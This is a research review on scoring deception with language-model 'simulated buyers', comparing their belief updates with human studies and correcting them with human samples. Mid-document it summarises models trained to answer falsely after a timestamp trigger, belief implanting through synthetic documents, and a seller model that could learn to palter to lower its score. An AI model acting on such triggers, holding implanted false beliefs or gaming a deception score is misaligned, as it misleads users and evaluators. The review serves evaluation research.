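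GPT-OSS-120B became less consistent when the prompt included irrelevant remarks, such as that the person asking had drunk coffee that morning or that their phone battery was at 70%. Some remarks increased the guaranteed profit about tenfold. This is a concern for simulated buyers because their prompts are full of such details. Averaging repeated answers helped only slightly, because 95% of the model's answers were the same all five times. Asking all 14 questions together removed almost all of the inconsistency.

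Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found a similar pattern with forecasts of public events. When they asked a model related questions in separate chats, its answers usually broke the laws of probability in more than half of the scenarios. When they asked the questions in a single chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

If the researcher asks both questions for a before-and-after score in one chat, the answers will be more consistent, but the second may stay close to the first because the first is still in the model's context. With separate chats, the answers may differ for reasons unrelated to the seller. A comparison conversation in which the seller says nothing about the basement would help measure that difference.

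The score also depends on how the model updates its probabilities when given new information. Pal and colleagues gave models some of a patient's measurements, asked whether the patient had diabetes, and then revealed the rest. The new probabilities typically differed by 0.24 to 0.50 from those that Bayes' rule implied, given the models' other answers. Six of the seven models predicted the diagnosis less accurately after seeing the extra measurements. But the models had to answer with a single letter and couldn't reason first.

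To test language models, Filbry and colleagues invented protein types and laboratory measurements for which they could calculate the correct probability after each result. All five models moved far from the correct answers without reasoning, but three newer models came close when they used it. On a harder version that required simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro made up simulation results. Its errors almost vanished once Filbry and colleagues let it run code.

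That kind of accuracy may make a model a poor stand-in for a buyer, even though a scientist wants it in an assistant. A simulated buyer that applied Bayes' rule perfectly would ignore the irrelevant clues that swayed Albertazzi and colleagues' participants, so a deception score based on its beliefs would not include any harm such clues do to people.

### What a scoring rule can do

A scoring rule encourages honesty only in someone who wants the prize. A language model promised $8 in its prompt gets no money, and the promise affects its answer only as any other prompt text might.

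Yamin and colleagues tested whether merely telling models that squared error would determine their score changed their answers, compared with the ordinary prompt. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, the answers changed no more than they did when the same prompt was repeated. Llama 4 Scout's answers differed by about 0.22, whereas random variation alone would produce a difference of about 0.14. The announcement therefore seems to have affected Llama's answers, but this doesn't show that they became more honest.

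Announcing the linear rule, which rewards exaggeration, would be a better test. It would show whether the model follows the incentive described in the prompt and changes its report from 0.75 to 1, or ignores the incentive and keeps reporting 0.75.

A scoring rule works differently when it is used as a reward in training, because training makes high-scoring answers more likely whether or not the model has any desires. Suppose the model repeatedly sees similar evidence about different basements, 70% of which stay dry. Under the quadratic rule, reporting 0.70 gets the highest average reward, so training should push the model's reports towards 0.70.

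But this reward teaches the model to judge basements accurately, and a simulated listener should make the mistakes a person would make. If people who hear "bone dry" in August report an average of 0.90, a model that has learned to report 0.70 judges the basement more accurately than they do but is a less accurate simulation of a buyer. The researcher could instead train a simulated listener by rewarding it for predicting what human listeners report or choose. Its answers would then be forecasts of people's reports, including any caution or centre bias in them.

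Andrews and Sarkar suggest using consistency as a training reward, which would not require knowing the outcomes. This could remove contradictions between a buyer's answers but would not necessarily make them accurate, since a model that was certain every basement stayed dry would also be consistent.

### What the buyer is not supposed to know

A simulated buyer may draw on facts that the buyer shouldn't know but the model has in its prompt or remembers from training, as happened in experiments by Zhang and by Lee and colleagues. The method used to read the buyer's belief can make this leak worse. A classifier trained to separate true statements from false ones is useful for finding out what the model itself takes to be true. If the prompt contains a survey report that the buyer hasn't seen, the classifier may give "the basement stays dry" a low value because of the report, even though the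 buyer believes it. To measure the buyer's belief, a researcher would need to train the classifier on examples of what characters believe, including many false beliefs.

The wording of a question matters for the same reason. The model might answer "Does the basement stay dry?" with its own opinion, while "Does the buyer think the basement stays dry?" asks for a guess about someone else. The researcher should also keep the answer format the same before and after the conversation, because a change in format could look like a change of belief.

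Pal and colleagues used questions that opened after the models' training data ended, and Andrews and Sarkar used stock returns from after GPT-OSS-120B's release, so that the answers would not be in the training data. Some of Andrews and Sarkar's other models had more recent training data, which may have included some of the outcomes. Testing whether a simulated buyer's answers obey the laws of probability would not detect this kind of leak, because a model that had memorised every outcome would give perfectly consistent answers.

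### Holding a belief and acting one out

A model playing a buyer may also report what a buyer in a story would be expected to think. In fiction, a charming seller often turns out to be a crook, so the model might make the buyer suspicious whatever the seller says. A researcher could check for this by titling the exercise "a study of deception" in one version of the prompt and "a study of house prices" in another, and comparing the buyer's reported beliefs. The buyer can't see the title, so it shouldn't affect those beliefs.

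Experiments on models that give false answers help separate the two kinds of belief. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) had models answer questions and then rate how likely their answer was to be correct and how firmly they could defend it. When the researchers told Qwen3-32B to give a false answer in a set of two-option scenarios, its average rating of the answer's truth fell by 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, and its rating of how firmly it could defend the answer fell by less. The models still gave the same answers low ratings for truth in a new chat without the instruction to lie, which shows that they were producing false statements without endorsing them.

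The same comparison could help with a simulated buyer. Suppose the model gives the basement a 0.90 chance of staying dry when it answers as the buyer, but 0.60 when it reads the seller's remark in a new chat without a role. The model is then playing a buyer who is more trusting than the model is without a role. This isn't a fault in itself, since the model was asked to play a part, but the researcher then knows that 0.90 isn't the model's own estimate from the evidence.

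Training can make this check unreliable. Asad and colleagues also tested models that other researchers had trained to answer factual questions falsely whenever a message contained a trigger, such as a morning timestamp. Some of these models rated their false answers as likely to be true. The training might have changed what the models take to be true after the trigger, or only how they rate their answers, and the ratings alone don't show which.

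Implanting a false fact in a model could, in principle, produce a listener that starts out mistaken and doesn't have to pretend to be. In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (2025), researchers trained models on artificial documents that treated a false claim as true. They then tested the models with multiple-choice questions, open questions and direct comparisons between the false claim and the correct one. The models usually gave answers consistent with the false claim.

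A model can also give such answers by pretending. In a later experiment with Llama 3.3 70B, a version trained on 10,000 documents claiming that honey spoils quickly did worse on these tests than a version without that training that was told to pretend the claim was true. The pretending model scored 100% on all four tests. Another test used the dangerous false claim that bleach is a good sports drink and asked for advice on behalf of someone about to drink it. The pretending model went along with the claim only about 20% of the time, so the risk of harm mostly stopped it from pretending. But the trained model went along with it even less often, perhaps because the training had never properly implanted the claim. This test can expose some pretending, but it has not yet identified a successfully implanted belief.

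### Believing the accuser or the accusation

A listener also has to decide how much to trust the speaker. Suppose the seller tells the buyer that the surveyor exaggerates damp to sell repairs. A buyer who trusts the seller might reasonably trust the surveyor less, while one who already thinks the seller is a liar should give the accusation little weight.

In *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026), Yang, Wu and colleagues studied this choice in Werewolf, a game where villagers try to identify the wolves among them and the wolves try to mislead them. They took 1,224 messages from 200 games played by language models. In each message, one player accused or expressed suspicion of another. They had 40 versions of open-weight models, with 1 to 120 billion parameters, read each game from a villager's position. Each model rated both players from −3 (surely a villager) to +3 (surely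 a wolf), read the message and reported how far its beliefs had shifted.

The table shows the average shifts when the accuser was secretly a wolf. Positive numbers mean more suspicion.

| Earlier view of the accuser | Smallest models (up to 4 billion): accused | Smallest models: accuser | Largest models (30 billion or more): accused | Largest models: accuser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | +0.72 | −0.58 | +1.00 | −0.43 |
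| Neutral | +0.50 | −0.48 | +0.60 | −0.25 |
| Distrusted | +0.30 | −0.56 | −0.12 | +0.47 |

The smallest models mostly believed the accusation even when they distrusted the accuser, and they came to trust that accuser more. The largest models gave more weight to who made the accusation. When they distrusted the accuser, they became more suspicious of the accuser and slightly less suspicious of the accused.

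Yang and colleagues also treat the models' reaction to trusted accusers as a weakness. The accused player's rating rose by an average of 0.94 after a trusted villager's accusation and 0.96 after a trusted wolf's. But the models couldn't see which team the accuser was on, so a sensible listener who trusted both accusers equally would react to them in much the same way. If the models made a mistake, it was trusting the wolf beforehand or trusting anyone's accusation too much.

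The shifts may also depend on how Yang and colleagues asked for them. They showed each model its earlier rating and asked how much the message had changed it, which could anchor the answer or suggest that the rating should have changed. Asking for a new rating in a separate chat would avoid this, but the model might then reassess the whole game, so the difference between the two ratings would include more than the effect of the accusation.

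## Simulated and human listeners given the same messages

A researcher can test whether a simulated listener can stand in for a person by exposing both to the same messages, or at least the same persuader, and comparing how far their beliefs move. Three studies from the summer of 2026 did this, mostly with matters of opinion. Such matters have no true value *t*, so the studies can't show whether anyone was misled. But a simulated listener that reacts to messages differently from people is unlikely to give the right deception score on questions that do have a true value.

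### People and their simulated copies

In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in the UK how far they agreed with statements about universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs. Answers ran from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). For each topic, participants read three comments from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion, and then answered again.

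The researchers created a simulated copy of each participant. A language model received the same three comments as the person, along with the person's first answer, familiarity with the topic, scores on a short personality test, and personal details such as age and job. It then had to predict the person's second answer.

| Model | Average human answer minus average simulated answer | Average size of the error |
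|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.02 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.06 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | +0.07 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-32B | +0.06 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5 Mini | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.12 | 0.90 |

The middle column is close to zero because errors in opposite directions cancel out. If one person ends at 2 and their copy at 1, while another ends at −2 and their copy at −1, the average difference is zero although both copies are wrong by one point. GPT-5 Mini had the smallest average difference and the second-largest errors. Only Llama's average difference was statistically significant after Pohl and colleagues corrected for testing six models.

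The scale is four points wide, so the errors are 16% to 23% of its width. On a probability scale, errors of that size would be larger than the average rise of 0.14 that Costello and colleagues measured when a model promoted conspiracy theories.

Random errors would mostly average out over thousands of listeners, but some of these errors were systematic. People often kept their first answer, and when they changed it, they tended to change it a lot. The models made small changes more often, and most of them gave too many neutral answers and too few strong ones. Suppose a seller shifts the beliefs of 20 out of 100 real buyers by 0.5 and doesn't affect the rest, while all 100 simulated buyers shift by 0.1. The average shift is 0.1 in both groups, but a researcher who counted buyers misled by at least 0.3 would find 20 real ones and no simulated ones.

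The overall average can also hide overreaction. Some participants read mostly favourable comments and others mostly unfavourable ones. Copies that overreacted to everything would end up too high after favourable comments and too low after unfavourable ones, so the average would still look right. When Pohl and colleagues split the results by topic and by set of comments, they found differences that had cancelled out in the total. A dishonest seller pushes every buyer in the same direction, so the copies' overreactions would not cancel out.

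The models were also poor at predicting which comments people found convincing. Participants and their simulated copies ranked the three comments by how convincing they were, and the average correlation between the two rankings was between −0.04 and 0.02 for every model. People disagreed with each other about the best comment, whereas each model tended to rank the same comments highly whichever participant it was simulating.

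Even the wording of the statement affected some copies more than it affected people. Gemini's copies lowered their support for a basic income by 0.54 points when the statement they saw supported one and by 0.05 when it opposed one. People lowered theirs by 0.43 and 0.36 points respectively.

### Starting from the wrong belief

In a further test, the models had to guess each person's first answer from the personal details before predicting the second. All six again predicted too few strong opinions in the first answers, and all six then had a statistically significant bias in the final answers. This is not very surprising, because age, job and personality are poor predictors of someone's opinion of penalty shootouts. Three comments rarely change people's opinions much, so a copy that starts with the wrong opinion will usually end with a wrong one too.

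A wrong starting belief also distorts a deception score because it changes how far a message can move the listener. The naive listener, for example, multiplies the odds that the basement is dry by nine whenever the seller says that it stays dry. If the basement actually floods, a buyer who was already 95% sure that it was dry goes to 99.4%, for a score of +0.04. A simulated copy of that buyer that wrongly starts at 50% goes to 90%, for a score of +0.40. The seller then looks about nine times as misleading, even though the copy uses the correct update rule.

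Personal details did little to help even when the models had the real first answer. When Pohl and colleagues removed the demographic details, the personality scores or both from the prompts of three models, accuracy did not change consistently. A researcher would therefore do better to ask people what they believe about basements than to give each simulated buyer an age and a job.

In a simulation with several rounds, the listener's belief at the end of one round is the starting belief for the next. Pohl and colleagues warn that the errors may build up across rounds, a problem they call "simulation drift". They infer this drift rather than measure it, because their own experiment covers only one round.

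Models can simulate a person better when given much richer information about them. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that built simulated versions of 1,000 people from long interviews. The simulations predicted the people's answers to a large social survey 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. But *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports on another study in which such "digital twins" did not yet replicate the views of the individuals they imitated. Even a twin that reproduces what someone thinks about basements today may not predict how that person would react to a seller.

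### Replies that changed someone's mind

Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, took their human data from ChangeMyView, where people who post an opinion award a "delta" to any reply that changes their view. From 2,262 posts, they collected 3,016 pairs of replies, each pairing one that had earned a delta with one that had not. They had eight language models play the author of the post, read one reply at a time and report whether it had changed the author's view.

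The study measures agreement by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Half of the replies had earned a delta, so a guesser would be right half the time whichever answer they favoured, and

kappa = (share of correct judgments − 0.5) / 0.5.

The scores ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5, so the models judged between 54% and 59% of the replies correctly.

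The models were wrong about equally often, but in different directions. The table gives percentages of all replies. The last column can be calculated from the other two, and its correct value would be 50%.

| Model and role | Missed a reply that earned a delta | Accepted a reply that did not | Judged persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7, as the author | 30.9% | 13.4% | 32.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.5, as the author | 21.7% | 21.8% | 50.1% |
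| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, as the author | 8.0% | 37.6% | 79.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, as an observer | 38.2% | 8.6% | 20.4% |

If the replies had all come from one speaker, the estimated share of people whose minds the speaker changed would have been a third with GLM and four fifths with Gemini.

The last row shows how much the results depend on the prompt. Gemini judged 80% of the replies persuasive when it played the author, but only 20% when it was an observer predicting whether the reply would change the author's view. Its accuracy hardly changed (54% and 53%). All eight models were more resistant as observers. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model tends to give way to an argument addressed to it, and is under less pressure to agree when the argument is addressed to someone else. The same seller might therefore get a high deception score from a simulated buyer that answers for itself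 and a low one from a judge model that guesses the buyer's beliefs.

The models also responded to different things than people did. This could change how they rank speakers, whereas a model that was only too easy or too hard to persuade might still rank them correctly. People were more likely to award a delta to a reply that used different words from the original post, which suggests that the reply brought in something new, but the models were less likely to accept such a reply. Purely emotional replies changed the mind of the post's author 42% of the time, while the models accepted them 24% of the time, though there were only about 60 such replies. A simulated listener that responded this way would underestimate how well a seller could persuade people with a moving story about the family who lived in the house.

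Averaging over several models would not solve the problem, because the models agreed with each other much more than any of them agreed with people.

A delta is a rough measure of belief change. It shows that the author publicly acknowledged a change but not how large the change was, so conceding a detail counts the same as abandoning the whole opinion. A reply without a delta may have persuaded an author who never said so. Chen and colleagues also counted only deltas given directly to the first reply, so a reply without one may have started an exchange that persuaded the author later. The models had no information about the author beyond the post. No listener could reach a kappa of 1 under these conditions, and it would help to know how well other people could predict the deltas.

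Mistakes in the labels can't explain all of the disagreement, though. Suppose 40% of the replies without a delta had in fact changed the author's mind. A listener who judged every reply perfectly would then disagree with 20% of the labels and have a kappa of 0.6, far above 0.178. Mistakes in the labels also can't explain why Gemini's verdicts changed so much between the two prompts, since the replies were the same.

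### Beliefs after each message

Asking people for their belief only before and after a conversation misses how it changed in between. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people for their belief after every message from GPT-5, which always argued against their starting position. In 84 conversations about whether social media are making people stupid, 44 people hardly moved (0.04 on average), while the other 40 moved a long way (0.44). Those 40 changed their minds early, then moved partly back toward their original view.

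The researchers compared three simulated listeners. The first was an ordinary language model playing a person. The second was the same, except that its prompt also described some related beliefs. The third, the Bayesian-network listener, kept its beliefs outside the language model, in a network that connected the main belief to three or four related ones. If the main belief was "the basement stays dry", the related beliefs might be "the street has flooded before" and "the drains are new".

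When a message arrives, the network listener processes it in three steps:

1. A language model splits the message into separate claims. It rates how strongly each one supports the persuader's side, which beliefs it concerns, and how far it relies on logic, emotion or authority.
2. A formula updates the probabilities in the network.
3. A language model writes a reply that fits the new beliefs.

Let *s* be the support rating, from 0 to 1, and let *f* be the claim's strength, which depends on its relevance and on how much this listener cares about logic, emotion or authority. A claim in favour of a belief multiplies its odds by

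1 + *f* × 2(*s* − 0.5).

With *f* = 0.5 and *s* = 0.9, the odds rise by a factor of 1.4, which moves a belief of 0.50 to 0.58, much less than the naive listener's jump to 0.90. The connections in the network then pass part of the change to the main belief.

Moore and colleagues tested the three listeners by giving each one a real participant's starting beliefs, running a new conversation and measuring how far its final beliefs and belief changes were from those of people who had started with similar beliefs. The average error was 0.143 for the network and 0.145 for both the plain model and the model with related beliefs in its prompt. Using one person's results in place of another's gave an average error of 0.151. The test covered only one statement, and Moore and colleagues call it a pilot.

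A simulated listener can match or beat the human figure without responding like any individual person. Suppose half of people move by 0.04 and half by 0.44, roughly as in the two groups. A listener that always moves by 0.24 is wrong by 0.20 every time. Another person chosen at random is exactly right half the time and wrong by 0.40 the other half, so the average error is also 0.20.

Moore and colleagues had a language model rate how human the listeners' conversations and belief changes looked. It gave the network listener 81 out of 100, real people 80 and the plain model 65. These ratings favour the network more clearly than the errors do, but they reflect only one language model's impression of what people are like.

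### A persuader that only repeats the claim

The three listeners then faced six persuaders. Five were leading language models, and the sixth, the repeater, sent the same sentence every turn, saying either that the statement was true or that it was false. Each persuader had 405 conversations with each kind of listener, spread over 27 statements. The last column of the table comes from a separate comparison with GPT-5 and shows how much further the listener moved for the repeater than for GPT-5.

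| Simulated listener | Error against people | Repeater's rank out of six | Extra movement for the repeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 0.145 | 2nd | +0.08 |
| Model with related beliefs in its prompt | 0.145 | 1st | +0.10 |
| Bayesian network | 0.143 | 6th | −0.07 |

In one pair of conversations about internet censorship, the plain model's belief started at the same point and moved by 0.89 with the repeater and by 0.003 with GPT-5.

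This disagreement could not be predicted from the errors in the first column, which are very similar. The test against people used only one persuader, GPT-5, so it measured how well each simulated listener reproduced people's reactions to GPT-5. It did not measure how the listeners would react to a speaker who argued differently, which we need to know to compare speakers.

Suppose a seller who palters misleads human buyers by 0.20 and a seller who just repeats that the basement is dry misleads them by 0.05. A simulated buyer that doubles every effect would keep the sellers in the right order, but one that is less misled by palters and more misled by repetition than humans are might give scores of 0.10 and 0.30, reversing the order. A company that used those scores to choose the more honest seller would choose the wrong one, and a model trained to lower its score could switch from repeating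 to paltering.

The network's ranking seems more believable, but the network's design partly guarantees that ranking. In the network, a claim's strength depends on its logic, emotion or authority, and a bare assertion has hardly any of these. Moore and colleagues did not test the repeater on people, so their results show that the choice of simulated listener can change the ranking, but not which ranking is right. The order of the leading models also changed, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was much less persuasive with the network than with the other two simulated listeners.

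An earlier experiment did compare persuaders, using both artificial and human listeners. In Moore, Cooper and colleagues' *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), a persuader tried to get a listener to choose one of three policy proposals by revealing facts about them. Listeners would prefer the persuader's proposal if they learned two particular facts but a different one if they learned everything, so the persuader had to withhold some facts to succeed.

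When the listener was a program that responded only to facts, and persuaders couldn't see what it knew or valued, people did moderately well at persuading it and OpenAI's o3 did no better than chance. With human listeners, o3 was the better persuader, although its lead was statistically significant only when persuaders could see what the listener knew and wanted. Testing o3 only on the program with hidden values would therefore have suggested that it was worse than people at this kind of selective disclosure.

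Adding a repeater to a comparison of speakers takes almost no work. If it ranks near the top, the researcher should check the simulated listener against people before trusting the rest of the ranking.

### Predicting average effects

Models seem to do better at predicting a group's average response to a message. In Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues' working paper *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, GPT-4 simulated representative samples of Americans in 70 survey experiments. Its predicted effects correlated at 0.85 with the 476 effects the experiments found, and its predictions were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters. Memory of published results doesn't seem to explain this, because the correlation stayed high for studies that were not yet public when the model's training data ended.

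*Nature* later published a version of the study with slightly different data. In an account of it, the economist Steve Bickley points out that GPT-4 was good at ranking treatments but predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. Combining its forecasts with people's worked better than using either alone.

Other results suggest that the errors in simulated effects are too irregular to correct by halving every score. Hullman and colleagues describe a replication of 156 experiments in psychology and management, where the correlation between simulated and real effects was about 0.5. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. A simulated buyer with that tendency could make an honest seller look misleading.

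Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, found that simulated participants reproduced the direction of the effects in three foreign-policy experiments, some with individuals and some with groups. They recommend using simulations to choose which treatments are worth testing on people. In a study of deception, a researcher could use simulated buyers to narrow 50 sales scripts to five, then test those five on human buyers.

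A simulated listener can predict individual answers well and still predict the effects of messages poorly. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, examined this using data from an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries received one of 11 climate messages or none. Three small language models predicted individual answers almost as well as regressions fitted to human data, with errors 7% larger. Their errors in predicting the messages' effects were about 9 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 4 for the regressions.

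Li and Ji then chose the prompt that best predicted the individual answers of people who had seen no message. In eight of nine comparisons, that prompt made the estimated effects less accurate than the original prompt had. For Claude 3 Haiku's predictions of environmental action, the error rose from 8 to 44 points. Across countries, the correlation between the error in predicting individual answers and the error in estimating effects was only 0.10.

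A simulated listener can predict a person's final answer well from their first answer and still fail to measure how much a speaker misled them. If it always repeated the person's first answer, it would be exactly right about everyone who didn't change their mind, but it would give every speaker a deception score of zero.

Li and Ji also found that simulated people acted on their beliefs too consistently. Belief in climate change correlated with environmental action at 0.11 among the human participants and at between 0.39 and 0.75 for GPT-4o mini, depending on the prompt. When the model was told that behaviour usually changes less than attitudes, its estimate improved for one message, changed little for another and got worse for a third. A researcher who counts a simulated buyer's offers may therefore overstate how often a false belief leads to a purchase.

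### Correcting the score with a few people

Hullman and colleagues distinguish two ways of using simulated people. One treats them as interchangeable with real people, which partial agreement between the two can never fully justify. The other uses a human sample to correct the simulated responses statistically, and the best-known method for this is prediction-powered inference.

Suppose simulated listeners read 2,000 sales dialogues and give an average deception score of 0.30. The researcher draws another 100 dialogues at random from the same source and has both people and simulated listeners read them. On these 100, the simulated average is 0.28 and the human average is 0.18, so the simulated listeners overstate the score by 0.10. The corrected estimate is

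0.30 − (0.28 − 0.18) = 0.20.

The same sum can start from the human average: 0.18 + (0.30 − 0.28) = 0.20. The simulated listeners' average was slightly higher for the 2,000 dialogues than for the 100, which suggests that the 100 happened to be slightly less misleading than usual.

*Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) explains that the correction removes the simulated listener's bias because both simulated averages estimate the same quantity. Any bias appears in both averages and cancels out. The simulated listener doesn't have to be accurate for this to work, but the 100 dialogues must be a random sample of the same kind of dialogue as the 2,000.

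That condition is easy to break when the messages are conversations. If human buyers talk to the seller, they will ask different questions from the simulated buyers, and their 100 dialogues will no longer resemble the other 2,000. If they only read transcripts of the simulated buyers' conversations, the condition holds, but the score then measures what people believe after reading a conversation rather than after questioning the seller themselves.

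Without human data, running more simulations doesn't help. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) advises researchers to abandon the method if the model's bias is as large as the effect they are looking for, because even an infinite simulated sample would not reveal the effect reliably. In the example, running 20,000 more dialogues would only make the estimate of 0.30 more precise.

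### How many people a simulated listener saves

The correction removes bias, but the estimate is still uncertain because only 100 dialogues have human scores. The simulated scores reduce that uncertainty more if they closely track the human scores from dialogue to dialogue.

The researcher can give the simulated part a weight *w*:

estimate = 0.18 + *w*(0.30 − 0.28).

A weight of 1 gives the full correction, and a weight of 0 gives the human average alone. Let *n* be the number of dialogues with human scores, *N* the number with only simulated scores, ρ the correlation between human and simulated scores for the same dialogue, and σ the standard deviation of the human scores. With the best weight, the variance of the estimate is

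(σ²/*n*) × [1 − ρ² × *N*/(*N* + *n*)].

The first factor is the variance with people alone. If *N* is very large, the second is close to 1 − ρ². *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) therefore gives the rule of thumb that the simulated scores reduce the number of people needed by a fraction of about ρ², or *R*².

The table illustrates this for human and simulated scores that both have a standard deviation of 0.30. The second column assumes unlimited simulated dialogues. The other two use the example's 2,000 simulated and 100 human dialogues, where the human scores alone would have a standard error of 0.030.

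| Correlation | Human-scored dialogues needed to match 500 with people alone | Standard error, full correction | Standard error, best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 480 | 0.039 | 0.029 |
| 0.5 | 375 | 0.031 | 0.026 |
| 0.7 | 255 | 0.024 | 0.022 |
| 0.9 | 95 | 0.015 | 0.014 |

With a correlation of 0.2, the full correction is less precise than the human average alone, because it adds the simulated listeners' random errors to the estimate. The best weight is about 0.19, which gives an estimate of 0.184, barely different from the human average. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) notes that the best weight never does worse than people alone, since a weight of zero leaves the human average unchanged. But the researcher has to estimate the weight from the human-scored dialogues, which adds some error when there are few of them.

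A good simulated listener can greatly reduce the number of human ratings a study needs. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) gives an example with a sample of 2,000 and model ratings with an *R*² of 0.70, where only 65 human ratings are needed. According to the variance formula, those 65 combined with the model ratings are about as informative as 200 human ratings alone.

This formula needs the correlation between individual human and simulated scores. Hewitt and colleagues' 0.85 is unsuitable because it compares the average effects of different experiments. The correlation between individual scores can be low. For GPT-5.5, the best model in Chen and colleagues' study, a kappa of 0.178 implies a correlation of slightly under 0.2 with Chen and colleagues' deltas. If a deception study had the same correlation, unlimited simulated dialogues would reduce the number of human-scored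 ones by 3% or 4%, from 500 to a little over 480.

Comparing sellers requires human scores for each one. The simulated buyer gave the paltering seller 0.10 instead of 0.20 and the repeating seller 0.30 instead of 0.05. A researcher with human scores only for the paltering seller would conclude that the simulated scores need 0.10 added. That correction would raise the repeating seller's score to 0.40, even further from the correct 0.05.

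### Errors in the human reports

Prediction-powered inference moves the simulated average towards what people report, which may differ from what they believe. If centre bias makes people's reports change only 80% as much as their beliefs, a corrected score of 0.20 corresponds to a true score of 0.25. Recruiting more people would make the estimate of 0.20 more precise without bringing it closer to 0.25.

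The correction may even remove an accurate part of the simulated listeners' score. In the example, people's reports gave an average score of 0.18 on the shared dialogues, so their beliefs would have given 0.18/0.8 = 0.225. The simulated listeners' score of 0.28 was therefore too high by 0.055, and the other 0.045 of the apparent error came from people's caution in answering. To separate the two, the researcher would need questions with known probabilities rather than more dialogues of the same kind.
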